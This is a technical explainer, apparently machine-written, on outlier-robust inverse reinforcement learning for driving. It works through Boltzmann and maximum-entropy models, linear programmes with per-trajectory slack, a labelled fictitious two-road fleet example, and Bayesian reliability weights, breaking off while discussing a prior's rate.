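# Outlier-robust inverse reinforcement learning: learning a shared driving reward and identifying atypical drivers

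## Inferring a reward from driving data, and how unusual drivers distort it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of finding a reward function that would explain recorded behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward, a numerical score for what happens at each step, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns the highest total. Ng and Russell (2000) first formalised the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Driving is a common application because driving records are abundant, but people can rarely write down how they trade time against turns, tolls and risk. A reward fitted to those records can support route recommendation, human-like automated driving, or estimates of how undesirable drivers find a road.

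The records usually come from many drivers, and researchers commonly fit one shared reward to all of them. A few of those drivers may detour, drive dangerously or pursue some other goal, and an ordinary fit gives their trips the same weight as everyone else's. Outlier-robust IRL tries to address this. The method in *Outlier-robust inverse reinforcement learning and reward-based detection of anomalous driving behaviors* (Li, Shehab and colleagues, 2022) learns a common reward for the majority and identifies the outliers in the same computation. An outlier here is a trajectory or driver that the shared reward explains poorly, whether or not the driver did anything wrong.

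### Driving as a sequence of decisions

Driving is usually modelled as a Markov decision process. At each moment the driver is in a state s and picks an action a, and a transition function gives the probability of each next state s′. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and a trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions from one drive. The choice of states and actions depends on the scale of the problem. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) studies highway driving, so its states contain the positions, orientations and velocities of the driver's car and its neighbours, and its actions are speed and steering controls. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) studies route choice around Pittsburgh, with over 300,000 road segments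 as states and 900,000 transitions at intersections as actions.

A reward function R(s, a, s′) scores every step. The return of a trajectory is the sum of these scores, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The long-run value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and driving as well as possible afterwards. A turn onto a slow street can have a low immediate reward but a high Q if the street leads to an empty bridge.

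Most driving studies restrict the reward to a weighted sum of features, θ·f(s), where f(s) describes the road or the traffic and the weights θ set how much each feature matters. Ziebart and colleagues describe a path by 22 counts, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They assume that the weights do not depend on the destination, so they can estimate a single θ from trips to different places. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly and has an expert's routes to learn from. Learning a reward is useful here because the robot can apply the expert's preference for high speed limits and few stop signs at intersections the expert never visited, where it would have no turn to copy.

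The IRL problem is then to find R, or θ, given the road network and a set of trajectories. This requires an assumption about how a driver with a given reward would act, which Skalse and Abate (2024) call the behavioural model in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Because people make mistakes and have limited information, the simplest assumption, that drivers always take the best action, would let a single missed exit rule out an otherwise good reward.

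### From rewards to choice probabilities

The Boltzmann model allows for mistakes by making better actions exponentially more likely:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b))

The sum runs over all actions b available in state s. The parameter β sets how consistently the driver chooses higher-valued actions. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the driver comes closer to always choosing the best one. With β = 1, an action whose value is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

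Maximum-entropy IRL assigns probabilities to whole paths. Ziebart and colleagues require that the model's expected feature counts equal the average counts in the recorded trips. Many distributions over paths meet this requirement, and they pick the one with the greatest entropy, which adds no preference beyond the match itself. On a road network where actions have certain outcomes, the result is

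P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

where ζ is a path, f(ζ) its feature totals and Z(θ) the sum of the numerator over all possible paths. On a highway the possible paths form a continuum and nobody can compute Z exactly, so Huang and colleagues approximate it with a limited set of generated trajectories that start from the same state.

Maximum likelihood supplies the weights. The gradient of the average log-likelihood is simple:

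gradient = average feature counts in the recorded trips − expected feature counts under the model

If the recorded drivers cover more interstate miles on average than the model predicts, fitting raises the weight on interstate miles until the predicted and recorded averages match. Every recorded trip counts equally in the recorded average, so an outlier's detour distorts the weights by shifting the average that the model has to match.

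The two models can disagree about the same roads. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The Boltzmann model splits probability at each junction, so the separate route gets 50% and the two overlapping routes 25% each. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, set out the recursion that connects local choices to the maximum-entropy path probabilities. It replaces the value of the best continuation with a "soft" value that counts all continuations:

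V(s) = μ log Σ exp(Q(s, a) / μ)

Here μ corresponds to 1/β. In the three-route example with μ = 1, the shared stretch gains log 2 because two routes continue from it. Two thirds of the drivers therefore take it at the first junction, and each route ends up with one third of the drivers. The practical difference was modest on withheld taxi trips in Pittsburgh. The most likely path under the maximum-entropy model overlapped with the driver's actual path for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 77.3% for the Boltzmann model.

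### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Many rewards can explain the same driving behaviour. If all weights are zero, all routes are equally good, so any recorded trip counts as optimal. The Boltzmann model rules out zero weights when drivers prefer some routes, because drivers with zero weights would choose at random, but many rewards still fit the data equally well. For example, doubling all rewards while halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so the analyst has to fix one of the two scales by convention.

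Potential shaping is a less obvious source of freedom. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives the definition

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ can be any function of the state. One can picture Φ as a bonus that a driver receives on entering a district and pays back on leaving it. Along a trajectory the extra terms cancel, apart from a constant that depends on the starting point. In every state s the value of each action falls by the same amount Φ(s), and because the Boltzmann formula depends only on differences between actions, the choice probabilities stay as they were.

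Skalse and Abate prove that a Boltzmann policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and one other change, which moves reward between possible next states without altering any action's expected reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to continuous states and actions for entropy-regularised IRL, the family that includes the maximum-entropy model. More data from the same roads would not resolve this ambiguity, because Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that it persists even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. They show that demonstrations with the same reward but two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve it.

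Skalse and Abate find that the ambiguity in the reward is harmless as long as the learned reward is used only in the environment where it was learned. If trips are flagged as outliers for being improbable on the same road network, all the equivalent rewards therefore give the same flags. Conclusions about what a flagged driver wanted may still differ between those rewards.

### A running example: two roads and 100 drivers

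The following fleet is fictitious, an original illustration with its own worked arithmetic and no published dataset behind it. It has 100 drivers who make 10 trips each, and on every trip the driver chooses between a main road and a side road. There is only one decision per trip, so the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models coincide, and only the difference in reward between the two roads matters. Call this difference w, and fix β at 1. Then

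P(main road) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w))

Typical drivers have w = 2 and take the main road on 88% of trips (more precisely, 88.08%), while atypical drivers have w = −2 and take it on 12%. The contamination share is the fraction of training trajectories that do not follow the shared reward. Because every driver makes 10 trips, it equals the fraction of atypical drivers.

An analyst who does not know about the atypical drivers pools all 1,000 trips and fits a single w by maximum likelihood. The gradient is zero when the model's main-road probability equals the observed fraction p of main-road trips, which gives

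w = ln(p / (1 − p))

With a contamination share of 10%, the expected fraction is 0.9 × 0.8808 + 0.1 × 0.1192 = 0.8046, and w is about 1.42. The same calculation for other shares gives the following.

| Contamination share | Expected main-road trips out of 1,000 | Estimated w |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 881 | 2.00 |
| 10% | 805 | 1.42 |
| 20% | 728 | 0.99 |
| 40% | 576 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 500 | 0.00 |

The estimate falls faster than the average of the drivers' own rewards. At 10% contamination, that average is 1.6, but the fitted w is 1.42. The gap arises because pooling the data averages the drivers' probabilities, and near 88% the logistic curve is flat enough that a small drop in probability corresponds to a large drop in w.

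Collecting more trips from the same mix of drivers does not remove this bias. With 1,000 trips, the sampling error of the estimate is about 0.07, far smaller than the bias of 0.58, and more trips would only narrow the estimate around 1.42. At 40% contamination, the fitted reward implies that a driver takes the main road on 58% of trips, a rate that matches no driver in the fleet. At 50%, the main-road and side-road drivers are symmetric, and the trips alone give no basis for calling either group typical.

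### Carelessness, other goals and deliberate detours

The atypical drivers in the example consistently prefer the wrong road. Real outliers behave in more varied ways, which affects how much they distort the inferred reward.

Some drivers share the common reward but follow it carelessly or at random, which the Boltzmann model represents with a low β. Drivers who choose by coin toss weaken the estimated preference but can never reverse its sign. If the atypical drivers in the example chose this way, a 10% share would lower the estimate to 1.68 and a 40% share to 0.99, compared with 1.42 and 0.31 for drivers with the opposite preference.

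Other drivers act consistently on a different goal. In *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014) give the example of taxi drivers in Shenzhen. A driver with a passenger tries to reach the destination efficiently, while a driver with an empty cab tries to find a passenger soon, and these tasks call for quite different routes. Zheng, Liu and Ni also describe new drivers who are partly wrong about the cost of each road. These drivers have the same goal as everyone else, but in the data they seem to be optimising a different reward.

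Deliberate deviation is the case fraud investigators care about. Zheng and colleagues describe experienced drivers who know the efficient route but take a longer one to earn more. Formally, such a driver also has a different goal, the fare, so the model may treat this case exactly like the empty cab. The two cases differ in the driver's knowledge and intent, which road choices alone seldom reveal.

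Recording errors can produce data that looks like it came from any of these drivers. Tran and colleagues argue that GPS error belongs in a separate model of how the data were generated and should not be treated as behavioural randomness. A badly matched GPS trace can put a car on a side road it never used, and an IRL fit without an observation model will treat that road as the driver's choice.

A shared reward is an approximation. Huang and colleagues object that using one cost function for all drivers contradicts the evident diversity of driving, and on highway data they found that a separate reward for each driver reproduced human trajectories more closely than one general reward. Drivers in any fleet will therefore have mildly different preferences, and whether a driver counts as an outlier depends partly on how much difference the analyst chooses to tolerate.

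### Flagging an action, a trajectory or a driver

Whether to flag a single action, a whole trajectory or a driver depends on how long the cause lasts. *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bastola, Pesé and colleagues, 2025) labels sudden braking and sharp turns, among other anomalies, in simulated drives. These may last only a few seconds in an otherwise ordinary trip, so discarding the whole trip would waste good data. An empty cab is unusual for one trajectory, but the same driver may carry a passenger an hour later, so the flag belongs on the trajectory. Inexperience and habitual fraud persist from trip to trip, so they suit a flag on the driver. Zheng and colleagues' basic model infers the reliability of each action, but to detect noisy trajectories they assign a single value to all actions in a trip.

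The unit also determines how much evidence supports a flag. In the running example with 10 atypical drivers, the expected number of side-road trips is about 195. Roughly 107 of them come from typical drivers, who take the side road only 12% of the time but are nine times as numerous. Flagging each side-road trip would therefore pick out typical drivers more often than atypical ones. Ten trips by the same driver are far more informative, because a typical driver has about a 0.04% chance of taking the side road on six or more of them, compared with 99.6% for an atypical driver.

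### Filtering first, flagging afterwards, or fitting jointly

The most direct remedy is to clean the data before fitting anything. Ziebart and colleagues started with about 13,000 trips by 25 taxi drivers and discarded roughly 30% of them as too short, too cyclic or too noisy. Such rules are suited to removing recording faults and fragments, but they are less precise at filtering out unusual behaviour. The test for cyclic trips may exclude a cab that circles while looking for passengers, yet it misses a fraudulent detour that contains no loop.

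Filtering demonstrations by behaviour soon becomes circular. Gammelli and colleagues describe ranking demonstrations by return and keeping the best, but this requires knowing the reward, which IRL is used to infer. Filtering on the choice under study is worse. If the analyst in the running example deleted every side-road trip as a detour, only main-road trips would remain, and the estimate of w would grow without limit.

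Another approach is to fit the reward to all the data and flag deviations afterwards. Bastola and colleagues describe this as estimating a reward baseline and then setting a threshold on how far a test trajectory may depart from it. For comparison, they reproduce one such method, from *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020). This approach is reasonable when the training data are clean, but any outliers in those data also influence the baseline used to detect them.

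In the running example, the log-likelihoods of a driver who took the main road on nine trips and one who took it once differ by 8w under a fitted reward with weight w. This gap is 16 under the true reward, but under the pooled estimate it shrinks to 11.3 at 10% contamination and 2.5 at 40%. With only one weight, the order of the drivers stays the same as long as w is positive, but a threshold chosen for a gap of 16 will miss nearly every atypical driver when the gap is 2.5. With several weights, the order can change too.

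Zheng and colleagues simulated drivers on a grid, made 10% of the trajectories unreliable, and compared their joint method with a baseline that ran ordinary Bayesian IRL and then scored each trajectory by its average action likelihood. The joint method recovered the reward more accurately and was better at separating the unreliable trajectories from the rest. It also detected unoccupied trips in the Shenzhen taxi data better than the baseline did.

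Estimating a good reward and deciding which trips to discount depend on each other, so a joint fit solves for both, either in one linear programme or by alternating between the reward and a reliability weight for each trajectory. Bastola and colleagues point out that existing IRL detectors, including Li and colleagues' joint method, still need a threshold tuned to each application. They also note that most of the code is not public, which makes it hard to compare the detectors on the same data.

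## Fitting the shared reward and the outlier flags with a linear programme

A linear programme is an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear in the unknowns. Standard software can solve one with many thousands of unknowns. IRL has used linear programmes since *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, where Ng and Russell assume a single optimal expert and search for rewards that make the expert's behaviour optimal. A fleet has many drivers, whose behaviour conflicts. A linear programme can still fit a shared reward to them if each trajectory may violate its constraints for a penalty, which then serves as that trajectory's outlier flag.

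### When a policy is optimal

Ng and Russell begin with the easiest case. There are N states and k actions, the transition probabilities are known, the reward R(s) depends only on the state, and the expert's whole policy is known. The actions can be relabelled so that the expert chooses a₁ in every state. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under a₁, and Pₐ the matrix under some other action a. The long-run values V of the expert's policy satisfy V = R + γP₁V, so

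V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹ R

where I is the identity matrix. Each entry of V is the discounted reward that the expert expects to collect from that state onwards.

The policy is optimal if the expert can never gain by taking a different action once and then returning to the policy. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture, derives the condition from this fact. The reward of the current state is the same whichever action the expert takes, so it cancels, and only the values of the next states remain: P₁V must be at least PₐV in every state. Substituting the formula for V gives

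(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a other than a₁

Everything to the left of R is known, so each row is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture from the Indian Institute of Science, instead expresses optimality as a comparison with every other policy. With 10 states and three actions, that requires 59,048 comparisons, whereas checking one-step deviations takes only 20 inequalities.

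We can write the two-road example in this form by having a junction J lead to the main road M or the side road S, and both roads lead back to J. Suppose an expert always takes the main road. Then V(M) = R(M) + γV(J) and V(S) = R(S) + γV(J), so the inequality at the junction reduces to R(M) ≥ R(S). On either road both actions lead back to J, so the inequalities there are just 0 ≥ 0, and the reward at the junction can take any value.

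### The margin, the bound and the L1 penalty

Many rewards satisfy these inequalities, including the zero reward and, as Fischer notes in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012), any other constant. Ng and Russell therefore add three elements to select one.

The first is a margin, the gap in each state between the value of the expert's action and that of the next-best action. They maximise the sum of these gaps. Large gaps clearly separate the expert's behaviour from the alternatives, whereas a constant reward has no gaps.

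Doubling every reward also doubles every gap, so the maximum would be infinite without a limit. The second element is therefore a bound, |R(s)| ≤ R_max. The third is an L1 penalty, which subtracts λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a 2018 explainer, describes its purpose as favouring simple rewards that are non-zero in only a few states. The full problem is

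maximise Σₛ minₐ [(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R](s) − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

subject to the optimality inequalities and the bound. The minimum and the absolute values are not linear, but two standard substitutions make them so. A new variable t(s), constrained to be no larger than any of the gaps in state s, replaces the minimum. Another variable u(s), constrained to be at least R(s) and at least −R(s), replaces the absolute value.

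In the loop with R_max = 1, the objective is R(M) − R(S) − λ(|R(J)| + |R(M)| + |R(S)|). For any λ below 1, the solution is R(M) = 1, R(S) = −1 and R(J) = 0. For any λ above 1, all three rewards are zero. Fischer describes the same switch in general, with a critical value λ₀ above which the reward is zero everywhere. A λ just below λ₀ gives the simplest reward that is not zero everywhere.

The solution of ±1 comes entirely from the bound. An expert who slightly prefers the main road and one who would drive an hour to reach it both always take it, so they get the same fitted reward. The Boltzmann model can distinguish such drivers by how often they choose the worse road, but Ng and Russell's first programme assumes that they never choose it.

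The L1 penalty also assumes that the true reward is sparse. This suits the test problem from Ng and Russell that The Gradient reproduces, in which only one state has a reward. On a road network, a reward on only a few segments would be implausible, because nearly every segment should have some negative reward for the driver. It is more plausible that drivers care about only a few features of the road.

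### From a known policy to recorded trips

Ng and Russell's second programme restricts the reward to a weighted sum of features, R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s), with each weight αᵢ between −1 and 1. The value of a policy is then also a weighted sum, V = α₁V₁ + … + α_dV_d, where Vᵢ is the value the policy would have if feature i were the whole reward. The optimality inequalities therefore remain linear in the weights. If there are infinitely many states, there are infinitely many inequalities, so Ng and Russell impose them only on a finite sample of states.

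Features create a new difficulty, because there may be no non-zero weights that make the expert optimal. Brown University (2024) gives this as the reason for a soft penalty in its lecture on the method. If x is the gap between the expert's action and an alternative, the programme maximises the sum of p(x), where

p(x) = x if x ≥ 0, and p(x) = 2x if x < 0

so that a violated inequality counts double. Fischer reports that the factor of 2 is a heuristic choice. The same function can be written as p(x) = x − max(0, −x). The last term is the amount by which the inequality fails, which is exactly what a slack variable measures. Ng and Russell's programme thus already tolerated violations at a price, though the violations belonged to states and came from limited features, with no thought of unusual people.

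The third programme handles the realistic case in which only some trajectories are available. As Fischer and The Gradient describe it, the procedure has four steps:

1. For each feature, compute the discounted total φᵢ(s₀) + γφᵢ(s₁) + γ²φᵢ(s₂) + … along each recorded trip, and average over the trips.
2. Simulate a random policy from the same starting state and compute its average totals in the same way.
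3. Solve a linear programme for the weights that maximise the sum of p(expert's value − candidate's value) over all candidate policies so far.
4. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the candidates and return to step 3, until the reward is satisfactory.

Brown University considers this algorithm impractical but an important first step. Each round requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem, which takes a lot of computation on a large network.

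For a fleet, the more serious weakness is that step 1 averages all trips, as maximum-entropy IRL does. Because no constraint belongs to an individual trip, the method cannot flag one as an outlier. Martin, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, lists related problems with human examples: people solve the same task in different ways, and even one person is not always consistent. The Gradient reports that Ng and Russell named suboptimal behaviour as an important problem for later work.

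### One slack variable per trajectory

Giving each driver a separate set of constraints does not solve the problem if every constraint must hold. In the loop, a driver who always takes the main road requires R(M) ≥ R(S), and one who always takes the side road requires R(S) ≥ R(M). Only R(M) = R(S) satisfies both, so a single contrary driver would erase the preference of 99 others.

Slack variables solve this problem. They appear in maximum margin planning, which Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich published in 2006 and Fischer describes in detail. The method learns costs instead of rewards, and it requires each demonstrated route to have a lower cost than every alternative by a margin. There may be no weights that satisfy this for all demonstrations, so each demonstration has its own non-negative slack to guarantee that a solution exists. The objective is the average slack plus a penalty on the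 squared size of the weights. Fischer warns that the method still assumes the demonstrations are nearly optimal and often fails to find a clearly separating cost function when they are not.

The squared penalty makes that problem quadratic. With Ng and Russell's bound and L1 penalty in its place, the result is a linear programme:

minimise Σᵢ ξᵢ + λ Σⱼ |θⱼ|

subject to θ·(fᵢ − f′) ≥ m − ξᵢ, ξᵢ ≥ 0 and |θⱼ| ≤ 1

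Here fᵢ holds the feature totals of trajectory i, f′ those of an alternative route with the same start and destination, m is the margin and ξᵢ is the slack. Each pair of trajectory and alternative has its own constraint, but all the constraints for one trajectory share one slack. The slack is zero if the trajectory's reward exceeds that of every alternative by at least m, and otherwise equals the largest shortfall from that margin. Listing every alternative route is impossible on a real network, so the analyst would start with a few, find the best competing route under the current weights, add it and solve again, much as in Ng and Russell's third programme.

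A slack is similar to a residual in statistics, the part of an observation that a fitted model does not explain. Werner (2025), in *Applications of Robust Statistics in Autonomous Driving*, points out that a wrong measurement can lie well inside the normal range and be detectable only from its residual. Similarly, a detour may use ordinary streets and stand out only when compared with the best route under the shared reward.

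The margin m must be positive. If m = 0, setting all weights to zero satisfies every constraint with no slack and is therefore optimal, even though the resulting reward explains nothing and no driver is flagged. With a positive margin, zero weights add m to the total slack for every trajectory. They are still allowed, but they are optimal only if no other reward gives a lower total.

### Why the programme sums slack instead of counting outliers

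An analyst who wants the reward that fits as many drivers as possible would really like to minimise the number of trajectories with positive slack. This can be written with a variable zᵢ that is 1 if trajectory i is an outlier and 0 if it is not:

minimise Σᵢ zᵢ subject to θ·(fᵢ − f′) ≥ m − B zᵢ

where B is a number large enough to switch off the constraint. Because each zᵢ must be 0 or 1, this is an integer programme, and finding the largest set of linear inequalities that can hold together is NP-hard in general. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 outliers among 100 drivers. Good solvers avoid trying them all, and with a single weight one could simply scan its possible values, but neither fact helps much with dozens of features and thousands of trips.

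Summing the slacks instead of counting the nonzero ones replaces the jump from 0 to 1 with a straight line, so an ordinary linear programme is enough. Many slacks still come out at exactly zero, for the same reason that an L1 penalty sets many rewards to exactly zero. Unlike a count, though, the sum grows with the size of each violation, so one extreme trajectory can affect the weights more than several mild ones.

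### Li and colleagues' method

Li and colleagues applied linear-programming IRL to anomalous driving in a paper for the IEEE's intelligent transportation conference in October 2022. Giving each trajectory its own slack variable is a natural way to get a shared reward and a set of outliers from one linear programme. The programme above combines elements of Ng and Russell's work with maximum margin planning and does not reproduce Li and colleagues' formulation.

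Later literature gives little independent evidence on how well the method works. Bastola and colleagues did not reproduce it, so their benchmark of more than 14,000 simulated trajectories contains no score for it. Werner's survey of robust statistics in autonomous driving covers learning from partly corrupted demonstrations but does not cite the method.

Werner's survey describes two other methods. The first randomly divides the demonstrations into batches, averages the likelihood within each batch and optimises the median of those averages. This protects the learned behaviour from a corrupted minority but does not identify the corrupted demonstrations. The second detects demonstrations that accomplish the task by illegal means, but needs a small initial set that is guaranteed to be clean. A slack programme marks individual trajectories without a clean set, but using one requires assuming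 that most of the fleet is worth fitting.

### The running example at 10% contamination

At 10% contamination, the fictitious fleet has 90 typical drivers, who take the main road on 88% of trips, and 10 atypical drivers, who take it on 12%. Let d = R(M) − R(S) be the reward difference, with −1 ≤ d ≤ 1. For each driver, let x be the share of main-road trips minus the share of side-road trips. The expected value of x is 0.76 for typical drivers and −0.76 for atypical ones.

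The product d·x has a simple meaning. It is the driver's average reward per trip minus the reward the same driver would have earned by choosing the other road every time. The programme asks this difference to be at least 0.5:

minimise Σᵢ ξᵢ subject to d·xᵢ ≥ 0.5 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

At d = 0 every driver has a slack of 0.5 and the total is 50. Raising d reduces the slack of the 90 typical drivers and increases that of the 10 atypical ones, so the total falls by about 0.61 for each step of 0.01. At d = 0.5 / 0.76, or about 0.66, the typical drivers reach the margin and their slack is zero. The atypical drivers have d·x = −0.5 and a slack of 1.0 each, so the total is 10. Increasing d further only adds to the atypical drivers' slack, and at d = 1 the total is 12.6. Negative values of d give totals above 50. The minimum is therefore at d ≈ 0.66, where only the 10 atypical drivers have slack.

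The value of d and the maximum-likelihood estimate w are on different scales, so 0.66 and 1.42 should each be compared with the corresponding value in a fleet without atypical drivers. In that fleet, every d from 0.66 to 1 gives zero slack, and a small L1 penalty selects 0.66. The 10% contamination therefore leaves d unchanged but lowers w from 2.00 to 1.42. At some other contamination shares, d does change.

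Real drivers do not take the main road on exactly 88% of 10 trips, and some typical drivers take it only six or seven times by chance. If we model the number of main-road trips with a binomial distribution and solve the programme with the expected number of drivers at each count, the minimum is at d ≈ 0.83, with the following slacks.

| Main-road trips out of 10 | Slack | Typical drivers (of 90) | Atypical drivers (of 10) |
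|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 0 | 80.4 | 0.0 |
| 7 | 0.17 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.67 to 0.83 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 0 to 2 | 1.00 to 1.33 | 0.0 | 8.9 |

About 10 typical drivers now have some slack, as many as there are atypical drivers. An analyst who flags everyone with positive slack would therefore be wrong about roughly half of the flagged drivers. The size of a driver's slack separates the groups much better than whether it is positive, and flagging only drivers with slack above 0.6 would produce almost no mistakes here.

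Pooling a driver's 10 trips into one constraint also helps distinguish typical from atypical drivers. If each trip had its own constraint, x would be 1 or −1, the minimum would be at d = 0.5, and every side-road trip would have a slack of 1.0, whether the driver was typical or atypical.

### Choosing the features

Which drivers are flagged as outliers depends on the features in the reward. Suppose the side road is faster at rush hour, and 10 of the 90 typical drivers work only then. They want the faster road, like the other typical drivers, so they take the side road on 88% of trips. If the only feature is which road they took, their slack is 1.0, the same as that of the atypical drivers. If the feature is travel time, their slack is zero. When a feature like this is missing, slack often clusters by hour, district or type of trip instead of by driver, so plotting slack against variables left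 out of the reward can help identify the missing feature.

Too many features cause the opposite error. For example, if a feature recorded one atypical driver's use of side roads, a weight of 1 on it would cut that driver's slack from 1.0 to 0.24 and make the driver seem almost typical. Few analysts would add such a feature deliberately, but detailed location features can have the same effect if only one driver visits a place. A weight that changes the slack of only one or two trajectories is a warning sign. Refitting without those trajectories will usually bring the weight to zero.

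The scale of the features also affects the flags. The example uses shares of trips, so each driver counts equally. If x were a difference in trip counts, a driver with 20 trips would have twice the influence of one with 10, and any slack would tend to be larger. Distance causes the same problem for whole routes, since the feature totals of a long trip can differ more from those of the alternatives. Dividing by distance or by the number of decisions avoids flagging drivers merely for travelling far.

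### Choosing the margin and the penalty

The margin m sets the scale of the rewards. Halving it from 0.5 to 0.25 halves d to 0.33 and halves every slack, so the same drivers have slack. The size of m matters only relative to the bound on the weights. The largest difference that a typical driver can reach at d = 1 is 0.76, so setting m = 1 pushes d to its bound and gives typical drivers a slack of 0.24 and atypical drivers 1.76. Slack for most of the fleet, together with weights at their bounds, is therefore a sign that the margin is too large. If no driver has slack and all weights are near zero, the margin is probably missing or negligible because of rounding.

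In the example, the L1 penalty λ can be too large or too small. Moving d from zero towards 0.66 lowers the total slack by 60.9 per unit of d. If λ is above 60.9, the penalty outweighs this reduction, so d stays at zero and every driver has a slack equal to the margin. The private feature for one atypical driver lowers the total slack by 0.76 per unit of weight, so the programme will use it whenever λ is below 0.76. If all 10 atypical drivers shared such a feature, perhaps because they work from the same depot, the reduction would be 7.6. A penalty between 7.6 and 60.9 keeps the common preference and leaves all 10 drivers flagged.

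These limits grow with fleet size because the objective sums the slack over drivers. With 1,000 drivers in the same proportions, d would remain in the reward at any penalty below 609, and the λ used for the smaller fleet would be ten times weaker relative to the total slack. Dividing the total slack by the number of trajectories, as maximum margin planning does, removes this dependence.

In a real fleet, the analyst won't know these limits in advance but can solve the programme for a range of penalties and record the weights and flags each time. As λ rises, weights that serve only a few trajectories should drop out first, and the slack for those trajectories should reappear. Eventually the common preferences vanish too and every slack equals m, which corresponds to Ng and Russell's λ₀. Drivers whose slack stays high between these two stages are the more credible outliers. If a small change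 in λ adds or removes a driver's flag, that driver's status depends on whether the analyst counts a particular feature as a legitimate reason for choosing a road.

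## Fitting the shared reward with a reliability weight for each trajectory

A linear programme can allow an unusual trajectory to violate its constraints at a penalty. Another option is to keep the Boltzmann model and give some choices less weight when fitting the reward. Zheng and colleagues do this in their robust Bayesian IRL, which learns the reward and infers a reliability weight from 0 to 1 for each observation.

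### A weight inside the choice probabilities

Zheng and colleagues build on ordinary Bayesian IRL, the method in Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). This method starts with a prior, the probability distribution over possible rewards held before seeing any data, and uses the expert's actions to update it to a posterior distribution. The probability of each action follows the Boltzmann model, with α in place of β and Q\* for the long-run values. Ramachandran and Amir use a single α for all the expert's actions and describe it as the degree of confidence in the expert's ability to choose well.

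Zheng and colleagues instead give every observed action its own α and infer it from the data. At α = 1 the action counts fully. At α = 0 all actions are equally probable whatever the reward, so the observation carries no information about the reward and the fit ignores it. In between, α reduces the influence of the observation. In the two-road example, a trip pulls the estimate of w up or down by

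α × (observed choice − predicted probability of the main road)

where the observed choice is 1 for the main road and 0 for the side road. With α = 0.1, a side-road trip has less than a tenth of the pull it would have at α = 1, because the predicted probability also moves towards one half.

Zheng and colleagues learn a separate reward value for every state, which on a road network means every road segment, and leave reward features to future work. This avoids the problem of a missing feature such as travel time, but each segment's value then depends on the trips that inform it, so a few bad trips on a quiet street can strongly affect it.

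### Why the prior has a long tail

Without a prior on α, the fit could discount any trip that the shared reward explains poorly by lowering its weight. Zheng and colleagues assume "sparse" noise, meaning that most behaviour is close to optimal and a small part is badly wrong. A suitable prior should therefore pull α strongly towards 1 but have little effect once the evidence for a very low value is strong.

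They found no familiar distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 with this shape, so they changed the variable:

α = exp(−g²)

Here g can be any real number. (The paper calls it γ, the usual letter for the discount factor.) A value of g = 0 gives full reliability, and α falls towards 0 as g moves away from zero in either direction. The prior on g is a Laplace distribution,

p(g) = (c / 2) exp(−c |g|)

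which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. The rate c sets how quickly the tails fall.

A Gaussian prior would be easier to compute with, but its tails fall much faster than a Laplace prior's, so it tends to leave a bad trajectory with some influence on the reward. Under a Laplace prior with c = 1.22, the probability of a weight below 0.1 is 16%, and the probability of a weight below 0.01 is 7%. Under a Gaussian prior with the same height at zero, which has a standard deviation of 0.65, these probabilities are 2% and 0.1%.

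The idea comes from image recognition. Zhang, Yeung and Xing, in *Supervised Probabilistic Robust Embedding with Sparse Noise*, modelled photographs of faces partly covered by sunglasses or a scarf, where most of the image is intact and the rest is useless. On one set of these photographs, a model with both Gaussian and Laplace noise misclassified 22% of the faces, compared with 52% for a model with Gaussian noise alone. On general datasets with no known sparse noise, a version with Laplace noise alone was sometimes much worse than the Gaussian model, with errors of 62% against 18% in one case. Zhang and colleagues suggest that small errors throughout the data may be more common there than large, rare ones. The same problem could arise with a fleet whose drivers all differ slightly from one another, because Zheng and colleagues' model has no separate term for small differences and the weights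 have to account for them.

### Which rate the prior uses

Anyone reimplementing the method will find two different priors in the paper. The printed density is

p(g) = (β² / 2) exp(−β² |g|)

which is a Laplace distribution with rate β². A few lines later the same prior appears as a mixture of Gaussians with mean zero and variance τ, where τ follows an exponential distribution with density (β² / 2) exp(−β² τ / 2).

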